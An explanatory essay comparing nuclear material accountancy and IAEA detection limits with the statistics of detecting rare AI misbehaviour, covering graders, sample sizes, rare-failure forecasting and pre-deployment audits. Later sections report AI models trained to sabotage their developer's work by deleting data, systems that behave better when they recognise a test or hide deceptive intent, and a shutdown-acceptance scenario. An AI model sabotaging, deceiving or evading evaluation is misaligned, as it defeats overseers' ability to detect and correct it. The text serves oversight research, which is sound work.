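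Miller accepted that three technical improvements could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the process area, weekly near-real-time accountancy, and better measurement of waste. Lyman found little progress on these by 2005. On measurement errors, he cited the fact that the IAEA still expected a 1% error, as it had in 1990. That is weak evidence, because the IAEA has never revised the figure, and its 2022 target values imply a detection limit closer to 83 kg. His case on weekly accountancy is stronger, because a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances have to rely on estimates of what is in process. New neutron counters for measuring waste work well on pure material but help little with contaminated mixtures.

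The industry's own figures also support Miller's conclusion, though not his number. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, cites an analysis of Thorp that put σMUF for an annual balance at about 6.7 kg. This was a design target. Even if the plant met it, the detection limit would be 22 kg, and an 8 kg loss would raise the alarm only a third of the time. The office concluded that conventional accountancy appeared unable to assure detection of one bomb's worth a year at plants processing much more than 100 tonnes of fuel. (Miller sat on its advisory panel, so this was not a fully independent opinion.)

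One bomb's worth may also be less than 8 kg. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon would take 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a builder with low technical capability and 3 kg for one with high capability. Plutonium from power reactors is usually of a lower grade, so these figures don't apply to it exactly.

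Lyman concludes that states should not run such plants without highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion in time. Accountancy alone can't provide that assurance at the largest plants, so defenders have to show that the condition is too strict or that other safeguards meet it.

### The goal that the IAEA dropped

Until the mid-1980s the IAEA had a looser target, called the accountancy verification goal, of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3% is the expected error of 1% multiplied by the factor of 3.29. The table assumes, as the Office of Technology Assessment does, that used fuel is 0.8% plutonium.

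| Plant | Fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 30 tonnes | 240 kg | 8 kg |
| Tokai | 90 tonnes | 720 kg | 24 kg |
| Plant of Rokkasho's size | 800 tonnes | 6,400 kg | 211 kg |

A plant of any size would meet this goal if its staff measured as well as the IAEA expected. The goal could therefore show whether measurements were up to standard, but not whether a bomb's worth of plutonium could disappear undetected.

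The IAEA phased out the looser goal, and the inspection criteria it introduced in 1991 do not mention it. Lyman reports that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, since 8 kg was then the only target left. The Office of Technology Assessment's account fits that reading, because it links the change to a recognition that a plant could meet the looser goal and still have lost well over one significant quantity. Lyman suggests that the IAEA may also have dropped the goal to conceal "embarrassingly poor capabilities". Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for adopting the looser goal but don't mention that the agency had since dropped it.

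The newer criteria replaced the earlier goal with one that inspectors attain by completing a list of tasks, such as verifying records and measuring a required number of items. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington policy institute FDD, reports that in 2000 the IAEA counted its quantity goal as fully attained at three of the four reprocessing plants under safeguards. The IAEA said that full attainment, along with its other checks, gave a high level of confidence that nobody had diverted a significant quantity. But inspectors could complete every task at a very large plant and still have little chance of noticing an 8 kg loss.

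The IAEA's annual report to member states had less detail on attainment by 2010 and none in 2015. FDD attributes some of this to a new approach that judges each state as a whole. So the standard became stricter on paper, while outsiders lost an official figure that showed how detection worsens as plants grow. It is unknown whether the IAEA intended this. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, traces low expectations of safeguards to the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear energy, but that mandate is not evidence of why the IAEA dropped the figure.

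### Planning figures or pass marks

Defenders reply that the goals are meant to help inspectors plan, and that missing one doesn't mean safeguards have failed. INFCIRC/153 gives this view some support, since it makes timely detection the objective without specifying a probability of detection.

The IAEA has never had to meet all its inspection goals to conclude that no material was missing. In 1979 it fully attained only 27% of them, or 60% for material directly usable in weapons. At major facilities, the figure was 81% in 1990 and 69% in 1992. Yet apart from one Indian and one Pakistani reactor in the early 1980s, it ultimately certified that no safeguarded material had gone missing. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA investigates every case in which missing information could hide a diversion, and usually resolves it with later evidence such as the next inventory.

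That is a sensible way to deal with a late sample, but it doesn't help when σMUF is too large, because the next inventory has the same problem. The office's own position is easier to defend than either side's: if the IAEA could not show that other methods made up for the weakness of accountancy, it would have to conclude that it could not safeguard a plant like Rokkasho to the same standard as smaller plants. A lower standard may still be worth having, but other governments should be told which standard applies.

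### Seals, cameras and design checks

Inspectors can watch the routes by which stolen plutonium could leave the plant. To obtain 8 kg, an operator would have to draw off about 4,000 litres of freshly dissolved fuel, 800 litres from the last extraction cycle, or 30 to 40 litres of concentrated product. The dissolved fuel is so radioactive that the operator would need shielded pipes to move it. Cameras cover the areas where staff handle fuel assemblies and cans of product, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also compare the plant with its drawings during construction, while they can still reach everything. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore argues that judging safeguards by measurement error alone understates their effectiveness, though it found the contribution of the other measures very hard to quantify.

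Accountancy can make surveillance more effective. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley argue in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (1980) that frequent balances force a diverter to take small amounts, and so risk discovery many times. Suppose a diverter needs 40 removals of 200 grams, and guards and cameras have an independent 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 87%.

The same calculation is less reassuring when the diverter is the state. A government that controls the plant could install one hidden pipe and use it 40 times, with little extra risk each time. More than 1,000 lines pass through the shielding of a large reprocessing plant, and IAEA experts admit that design checks can never completely rule out hidden features. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals can't cover many parts of such a plant because of the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. For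 automated fuel plants, *Safeguarding Automated Bulk Handling Facilities*, by the IAEA's Zendel (1989), similarly assigns advanced surveillance to the stores and near-real-time accountancy to the process between them. Surveillance is therefore least able to help in the process area, where it is most needed to supplement accountancy. Process monitoring fills part of this gap, on the routes it covers.

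Surveillance equipment also fails. If a camera stops working in a store, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements and have to check the contents again. In a store of 1,000 cans, they need to check 438 for a 90% chance of picking at least one of four emptied cans. A loss of 8 kg spread evenly over all the cans would probably go undetected even if they checked every can. If surveillance fails in the process area, inspectors would have to rely on the annual material balance, which has a 9% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at a plant that handles 7,500 kg a year.

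Suppose cameras work 95% of the time and, when working, detect 90% of removals. A diverter who picks a day at random faces an 86% chance of detection. One who waits for a camera to fail, or causes a failure by cutting the power, faces only the 9% chance. Repeated failures would look suspicious, but a single one would prove little, because camera failure is an ordinary reason for missing an inspection goal.

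### Deterring a state with much to lose

A modest chance of detection may still be enough to deter a government. If p is the probability of detection, diversion is a bad bet when

cost of being caught / benefit of success > (1 − p)/p

With p at 26%, the figure for a 30-day balance at a plant of Rokkasho's size, a state's loss if caught has to be 2.8 times its gain if not caught. With p at 9%, the loss has to be ten times the gain, which is plausible for a prosperous country that depends on trade and allies. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that if a government seeking weapons came to power in Germany, Japan or Canada, it would be more likely to leave the treaty and build a large arsenal than to divert one bomb's worth a year. A state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose, and one that thinks it needs a bomb to survive has more to gain.

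The formula also treats an alarm as detection. At the large plant, the alarm would go off 5% of the time with nothing missing, and taking 8 kg would raise that only to 9%. The deterrent then depends mostly on whether investigators could tell a real loss from a false alarm, which at Tokai's fuel plant took years of argument and a $100 million clean-out.

India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa all made, or tried to make, their weapon material at plants outside safeguards. Safeguards may have deterred them from diverting material, or diversion may never have been the easiest route, so this history doesn't settle whether safeguards are effective. The IAEA now relaxes some checks at declared plants in states where it has concluded there are no secret plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence in the agency's ability to find secret plants, and that a state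 could send diverted material abroad for processing.

Deterrence works least well against terrorists. Lyman points out that they are immune to political pressure and may want only a few weapons, so detection after a theft could come too late. Preventing such thefts is formally the state's responsibility, not the IAEA's.

### Where to set the alarm

Inspectors can detect more losses with the same instruments if they accept more false alarms. The table shows the chance of an alarm when 8 kg is missing, for three false alarm probabilities.

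| Balance | σMUF | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that just meets an 8 kg limit | 2.43 kg | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Fuel plant handling 800 kg a year | 4 kg | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| 30-day balance, plant of Rokkasho's size | 8 kg | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Annual balance, plant handling 7,500 kg a year | 25 kg | 2% | 9% | 30% |

The two plants in the middle gain most from a lower alarm threshold. In the last row, raising the false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, raises detection by 21 points, so most of the gain comes from sounding the alarm more often whether or not anything is missing.

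A higher false-alarm rate also makes each alarm less likely to be genuine. If one 30-day balance in 1,000 includes an 8 kg loss, about one alarm in 110 would be genuine at a 1% false-alarm rate, one in 190 at 5%, and one in 360 at 20%.

The Office of Technology Assessment mentions consultations, investigations and political costs but doesn't put a price on a false alarm. Its other figures allow a rough estimate. Rokkasho was expected to cost $18 billion to $20 billion, so if the owner spreads that over 40 years, each idle week wastes about $9 million. Assume that every alarm stops the plant for a one-week inventory and occupies ten inspectors for five days. With 12 balances a year, the average annual costs are:

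| False alarm probability | False alarms | Cost of idle plant | Inspectors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | $1 million | 6 person-days |
| 5% | 0.6 | $5 million | 30 person-days |
| 20% | 2.4 | $22 million | 120 person-days |

Inspectors would have enough time, since INFCIRC/153 allows up to 2,400 person-days of routine inspection a year at a plant this size. The plant bears most of the cost. At the 20% setting, it would lose an amount equal to about a third of what the IAEA spent on safeguards worldwide in 1994. Many alarms would cost less, because staff could start by checking records and taking new samples. But these checks would often fail to resolve false alarms caused by systematic error.

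Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms. He makes a comparison with airport security, where people have put up with more of them since the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is poor because airport staff can usually settle an alarm in minutes by opening a bag. Kuperman and colleagues, Lyman among them, warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore alarms or switch them off, much as staff at Thorp ignored the gauge in the sump. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that if inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously, detection could become worse than before.

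In 1995 the IAEA told the office that its false alarm rate in practice was much lower than 5%, even for bulk material. The low rate probably means that inspectors were missing losses they could have detected, because they either set the threshold higher than the 5% rule requires or overestimated the measurement errors.

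## The statistics of detecting rare misbehaviour in AI evaluations

Like nuclear inspectors, people who test AI systems for rare misbehaviour have to decide what counts as an alarm, and they miss effects that are too small. In a typical AI evaluation, they give the system a set of tasks, record what it does in each run, and have a grader decide which runs contain misbehaviour. The grader is often another AI model, because people are too slow to read many thousands of transcripts. The result is an estimated rate, such as 2 bad runs in 1,000.

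An evaluation can miss misbehaviour because it has too few runs, because the grader makes mistakes, or because the test tasks differ from what people use the system for. More runs solve the first problem and part of the second, but not the third.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

Suppose a system misbehaves with probability p in every run, the runs are independent and the grader is always right. The chance of seeing no bad case in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

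p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models.

After 1,000 test runs with no misbehaviour, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 cases a day. Evaluators would need three million clean runs to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

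The bound is also a detection limit, because a system that misbehaves at a rate of 3/n has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in n test runs. A perfect grader never flags a harmless run, so the false alarm probability is zero. Such a test is much closer to inspectors looking for an emptied can than to a test on MUF, and the arithmetic is almost the same as for the can inspection.

The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a system passes with no bad cases. AdvBench, a widely cited test set, has 520 adversarial prompts, and the largest test set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

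| True rate of misbehaviour | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

So existing test sets are adequate for misbehaviour that happens once in 100 runs, but nearly useless for misbehaviour that happens once in 10,000. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of misbehaviour has fallen from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

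A more searching test can give stronger evidence from fewer trials. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much if an unsafe model misbehaved on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The 90% and 10% are also invented. To estimate the 90%, evaluators would have to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

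### Error bars and related questions

When some runs are bad, evaluators can report the standard error of the rate, as Evan Miller urged in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For independent yes-or-no results, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate of bad runs and n is the number of runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, the rate is 1% with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points.

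The formula gives a standard error of zero when no runs are bad, as if 20 clean runs proved that the system never misbehaves. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it on small samples for this reason, among others. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. One alternative they recommend starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 1,000 clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%, the same as the rule of three.

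A harder problem is that test questions are often related. Evaluators may write 25 variants of one prompt, or ask ten questions about one passage. A system that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too, so the variants share an error, as plutonium batches share a calibration error. Evan Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, which made the test only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

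The precision of an evaluation score can depend more on the number of independent sources behind the questions than on the number of questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much a model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when each set contained 10 variants of each of 10 templates. The usual error bars were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

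Survey statisticians describe the effect with the formula

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise. With 1,000 prompts in 40 groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

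If all 1,000 runs are clean, the rule of three with an effective sample size of 294 gives an upper bound of 1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers a model in which the misbehaviour rate varies from group to group. That model gives a bound of about 0.6%, still twice the bound for independent runs. In the worst case, where all the prompts in a group always have the same result, the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as 40 independent runs, and the bound is 7%.

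Evaluators can't always estimate the correlation from the test itself. Qiu tried a standard method on sets of 40 programming tasks that all came from a single code repository, and its intervals never contained the true score, because one repository provides no information about how repositories differ. IAEA analysts have the same difficulty when they have only a few inspections, and so only a few examples of systematic error. Qiu instead takes the estimate from earlier evaluations. For the mathematics problems, this predicted that the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52.

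Running each question several times has limited benefit, like measuring the same tank repeatedly. In Evan Miller's example, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the variance in the score. The rest comes from the choice of questions.

### A grader that makes mistakes

If a grader sometimes flags harmless runs, even a well-behaved system can be flagged, so evaluators have to judge whether there are more flags than the grader's mistakes would produce. This is the same kind of test as comparing a MUF with σMUF.

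Take an invented grader that flags 1% of harmless runs (its false positive rate, f) and 90% of bad ones (its sensitivity, r). If the true rate of misbehaviour is θ, the share of runs it flags is on average

flagged share = rθ + f(1 − θ) = 1% + 0.89θ

Suppose a grader flags 90% of runs with misbehaviour and 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 harmless runs, it flags 100 on average, and the flagged share has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000), or 0.0995 percentage points. By the 3.29 rule, the flagged share must rise by 3.29 standard deviations, or 0.33 points, for the test to be 95% likely to detect the misbehaviour. Each percentage point of runs with misbehaviour adds only 0.89 points to the flagged share, so the detection limit is 0.33/0.89, or about 0.37% of runs. With a perfect grader, the limit would be 0.03%.

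With a million runs, the standard deviation and the limit are both ten times smaller, which puts the limit at 0.037%. The same hundredfold increase in runs would have lowered a perfect grader's limit by a factor of 100.

This assumes that evaluators know the false positive rate exactly. Suppose instead that their estimate of 1% has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. That error is the same in every run, so it does not average out. Its variance adds to that of the flagged share:

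| Runs | Limit if the false positive rate is known exactly | Limit if it is uncertain by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.52% |
| 100,000 | 0.12% | 0.39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.037% | 0.37% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.37% |

Collecting more than 100,000 runs gains almost nothing. A limit of 0.37% is 37,000 cases a day for a system used ten million times a day. Uncertainty in the false positive rate acts like systematic error in a plant's measurements, and the remedy is again calibration. People have to label a set of responses and check how often the grader disagrees with them. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 harmless examples. More generally, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that with unlimited test runs, the width of the error bar depends only on the size of the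 human-labelled set.

A false positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. *AICompanionBench* (2026) compares 20 AI graders on conversations between people and AI companions, and their false positive rates range from 3% to 90%. Those conversations were probably harder to judge than most, since many depended on context.

### Correcting the rate

When evaluators know r and f, they can turn the formula around to estimate the true rate from the flagged share:

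θ = (flagged share − f)/(r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and several recent papers apply it to AI graders. If the invented grader flags 1.5% of runs, the estimated rate is 0.5/0.89, or 0.56%. If its false positive rate is actually 1.2%, the estimate falls to 0.34%. If it flags 0.8% of runs, the estimate is negative. The true rate can't be negative, but measurement error can produce a negative estimate, just as it can produce an apparent gain of plutonium.

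When misbehaviour is rare, false positives distort an estimate of its frequency far more than missed cases do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use an AI grader at the social network Pinterest to estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are false. Missing 10% of the real violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth.

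The correction works badly when r and f are close together, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the error bars can then widen sharply. It also points out that using one calibration for several AI systems assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. A new model may write in a different style and trigger more false positives, which would look like more misbehaviour.

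*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that assumes a system's failure rate is too high, and certifies the system only if the data rule this out, allowing for the uncertainty in r and f. A test on MUF starts from the opposite assumption, that nothing is missing. Suppose evaluators want to certify a failure rate below 0.1%, using the invented grader with its false positive rate uncertain by 0.1 percentage points. Even with a million runs, a system that never misbehaved would pass only 22% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, they would have to raise the limit to about 0.37%, the same as the earlier detection limit.

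This rule is safer for the public, because an imprecise test leads to refusals rather than false reassurance. If the IAEA adopted it, a plant would have to prove that less than 8 kg was missing, and the largest reprocessing plants would almost always fail.

### Reading the flagged transcripts

AI evaluators have one large advantage over nuclear inspectors. Each flag identifies a particular transcript that a person can read, whereas inspectors can't tell from a MUF that is too high which pipe or can to look in.

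If the invented grader flags 100 of 10,000 runs, reviewers can check all 100. If they find no real misbehaviour, false positives no longer matter and the bound is 3/(0.9 × 10,000), or 0.033%. This is slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the grader misses a tenth of bad runs. With a million runs, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 flagged transcripts, and the bound would be 0.0003% if they again found none. The calibration set needed about the same number of human judgements but left a limit of 0.37%, so evaluators who want to detect very rare misbehaviour should usually have reviewers check flagged runs instead.

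But reviewers don't always agree about what they read. At Pinterest, experts usually find that the false positives are borderline rather than plainly harmless. Some misbehaviour is also hard to see in a transcript. If a system deceives a user, the only evidence may be in its written reasoning, and a system may not write its intentions down.

Checking flagged runs doesn't reveal the bad runs that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If a grader catches 20% of bad runs, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs after n runs with no flags is 15/n, five times the usual 3/n. If nobody knows what share it catches, a clean result gives no bound. Evaluators therefore have to read some unflagged transcripts too, and when misbehaviour is rare, nearly all of those transcripts will contain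 none.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

Even with a perfect grader and unlimited runs, an evaluation measures only how a system behaves on the tasks in the test. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of long office tasks and never otherwise. If such tasks make up 10% of real use, the overall rate is 0.5%, or 50,000 cases a day if the system is used ten million times a day. A test of 10,000 runs that includes only 10 long tasks has a 60% chance of finding no misbehaviour, in which case the evaluators would conclude that the rate was below 0.03%. A test with no long tasks would find no misbehaviour however many times they ran it.

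Kaur makes the more general point that a clean test places no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption about how the two are related. A plant has a similar problem if it samples a badly stirred tank, because analysing the sample more precisely doesn't make it representative of the tank.

It is hard to tell how different the two are. Kaur compared two popular sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and the tests are supposed to imitate attackers, so the test prompts could be unlike ordinary use and still be close to real attacks.

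*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because it accounts for chance in which questions the test includes. Neither measure applies to questions of a different kind.

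The most direct solution is to test on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They planned one check to detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies, using a sample of about 700,000.

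By the rule of three, 700,000 clean replies would give a bound of 0.0004%. The team's threshold is higher, at 0.003%, because they assume that an audit will notice a new type of misbehaviour only after it has appeared ten times. They also allow for up to ten new types and accept a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. For a type to appear at least ten times with 99.5% probability, the expected number must be about 20, and 20/700,000 is about 0.003%. At ten million uses a day, misbehaviour just under that threshold would happen almost 300 times a day.

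Real conversations only show how people used the model in the past, and the sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

Evaluators can look for such failures by testing more often where they expect them, then correcting for the uneven sampling. If 10,000 runs from the riskiest 1% of uses contain no failures, the failure rate there is below 0.03%, and those uses add at most 0.0003% to the overall rate. But those runs don't measure the rate in the other 99%. Pinterest samples content more often if its models score it as risky, but gives every item some chance of selection, so its estimate still covers content that the models wrongly rate as safe.

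An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better during it. IAEA inspectors are partly protected from similar behaviour by operators because they choose their sample at random after the operator has finished preparing the store, when it is too late to refill an emptied can. But an AI system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in every run that evaluators see, and choosing tasks at random would then not help.

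### Point by point against MUF

Much of the vocabulary of nuclear accounting has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Nuclear accounting | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Random measurement error | Chance variation in the number of flagged runs |
| Systematic error | Error in the grader's assumed false positive rate |
| Reference material for calibration | Responses that people have labelled |
| Batches measured with one calibration | Prompts written from one template |
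| Throughput of the plant | Number of times people use the system |
| Book inventory | None |
| MUF | None |
| Significant quantity | None agreed |

A fixed rate of misbehaviour matters more as a system is used more, just as a fixed percentage of measurement error matters more at a larger plant. A rate of 0.01% means one case a day for a system with 10,000 daily uses and 1,000 cases a day for one with ten million.

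The most important difference is that AI evaluations have no book inventory. At a nuclear plant, honest books give the total that should be present, so a large enough loss shows up as a gap even if nobody imagined it, as with the leak at Thorp. Misbehaviour has no conserved total, so if evaluators have not thought of a type of misbehaviour, and no grader or auditor looks for it, it leaves no gap in the figures.

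In this respect, AI evaluation is more like process monitoring, which covers only the routes someone has chosen to watch. Open-ended audits like OpenAI's cover more routes, but they still depend on the auditor recognising something as wrong.

AI evaluations have no equivalent of the significant quantity, so it is difficult to say whether a detection limit is good enough. People argue about whether the IAEA's 8 kg is the right figure, but they can use it to say that a limit of 83 kg is ten times too high. A single figure could hardly cover all misbehaviour, since a thousand rude replies matter less than one successful attack on a hospital's computers. Kaur suggests working backwards from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and misbehaviour rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely beforehand, evaluators need about 900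 clean runs to choose between them. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, they need about 92,000. The calculation is sound, but the result depends heavily on the factor of 100, which is a matter of judgement.

It is also unclear whether small harms add up as small amounts of stolen plutonium do. Some do, since a system that moved a little money out of many accounts could accumulate a large sum, and a series of small changes to a company's software could together let an attacker in. But 80 unrelated lies to 80 users don't combine into a larger harm. For a harm that takes several steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that a record without failures puts an upper limit on the risk only if evaluators have a model of how much harm each failure does. Calculating CUMUF doesn't require such a model, because the kilograms can be added.

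### Counting chips

The computing hardware used to train AI systems can be counted. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to check that nobody uses large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The chips would occasionally save a copy of the neural network they were training, and developers would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how they had produced each copy. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

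The chips resemble the fuel assemblies in an item facility. Inspectors could also calculate a balance for the chips' computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its operator declares training runs that used 250,000 chip-days and says that the chips were idle for 30,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. The idle time is the weak entry because the operator could exaggerate it to hide a secret run, much as a plant could exaggerate its waste. The saved copies would give inspectors an independent check.

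Such accounts could show that someone had trained a large system without declaring it, but not how often that system, or a declared one, misbehaves.

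## Measured limits in AI tests and in deployment

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test finds no failures, if the test resembles real use and the grader works. Researchers have tried to learn more than this from small tests, and they have trained faults into AI models to see whether auditors can find them. Real incidents also occurred in 2026, and some went on for weeks before anyone at the developer understood them.

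### Forecasting rare failures

If evaluators send a model the same request 1,000 times and get two harmful answers, the request has an *elicitation probability* of about 0.2%. A single answer would almost certainly have been harmless, and the request would have counted as safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show. Their method has four steps:

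1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line to those scores against the logarithm of n, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least as high. Then extend the line to larger n.

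The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The theory predicts that the top end of most distributions takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁴, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while n has grown tenfold. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold:

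| Number of requests | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

A test of 1,000 such requests, with one answer each, would almost always find no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the upper limit would then be 3,000 harmful answers in a million. The forecast is much more specific, because on this line the riskiest 1% of a million requests would produce about five harmful answers.

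To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 requests to predict the result for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

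Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

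Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. It also worked on multiple-choice scenarios, such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown, where forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average.

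The method has been useful for at most a thousandfold increase in requests. For a system that people use ten million times a day, evaluators would need to test at least 10,000 requests to stay within that range for a single day. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend further, but checking this would take millions or billions of requests.

They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. That assumption would not hold if attackers learned from failed attempts or customers found new uses for the system. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unlucky sample can also change its slope a lot.

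### Auditors against planted faults

Staff at the Barnwell plant removed uranium to test whether their accounts would show the loss. AI researchers run a similar test by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that the AI developer Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge which versions were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

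Five models are too few to measure an auditor's accuracy precisely. An auditor who catches all three sabotaging models could still have a true detection probability as low as 37%, and one who flags neither of the two harmless models could have a false alarm probability as high as 78%.

The automated agent found only one saboteur on its own. It had flagged almost all the individual transcripts that contained sabotage, but its overall scores were averages over thousands of transcripts, and the harmless versions misbehaved often enough to hide the difference. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

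CUMUF has the same weakness against an abrupt loss. In the AI test, the saboteurs would have been easier to detect if the harmless versions had misbehaved less. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the public version of Claude.

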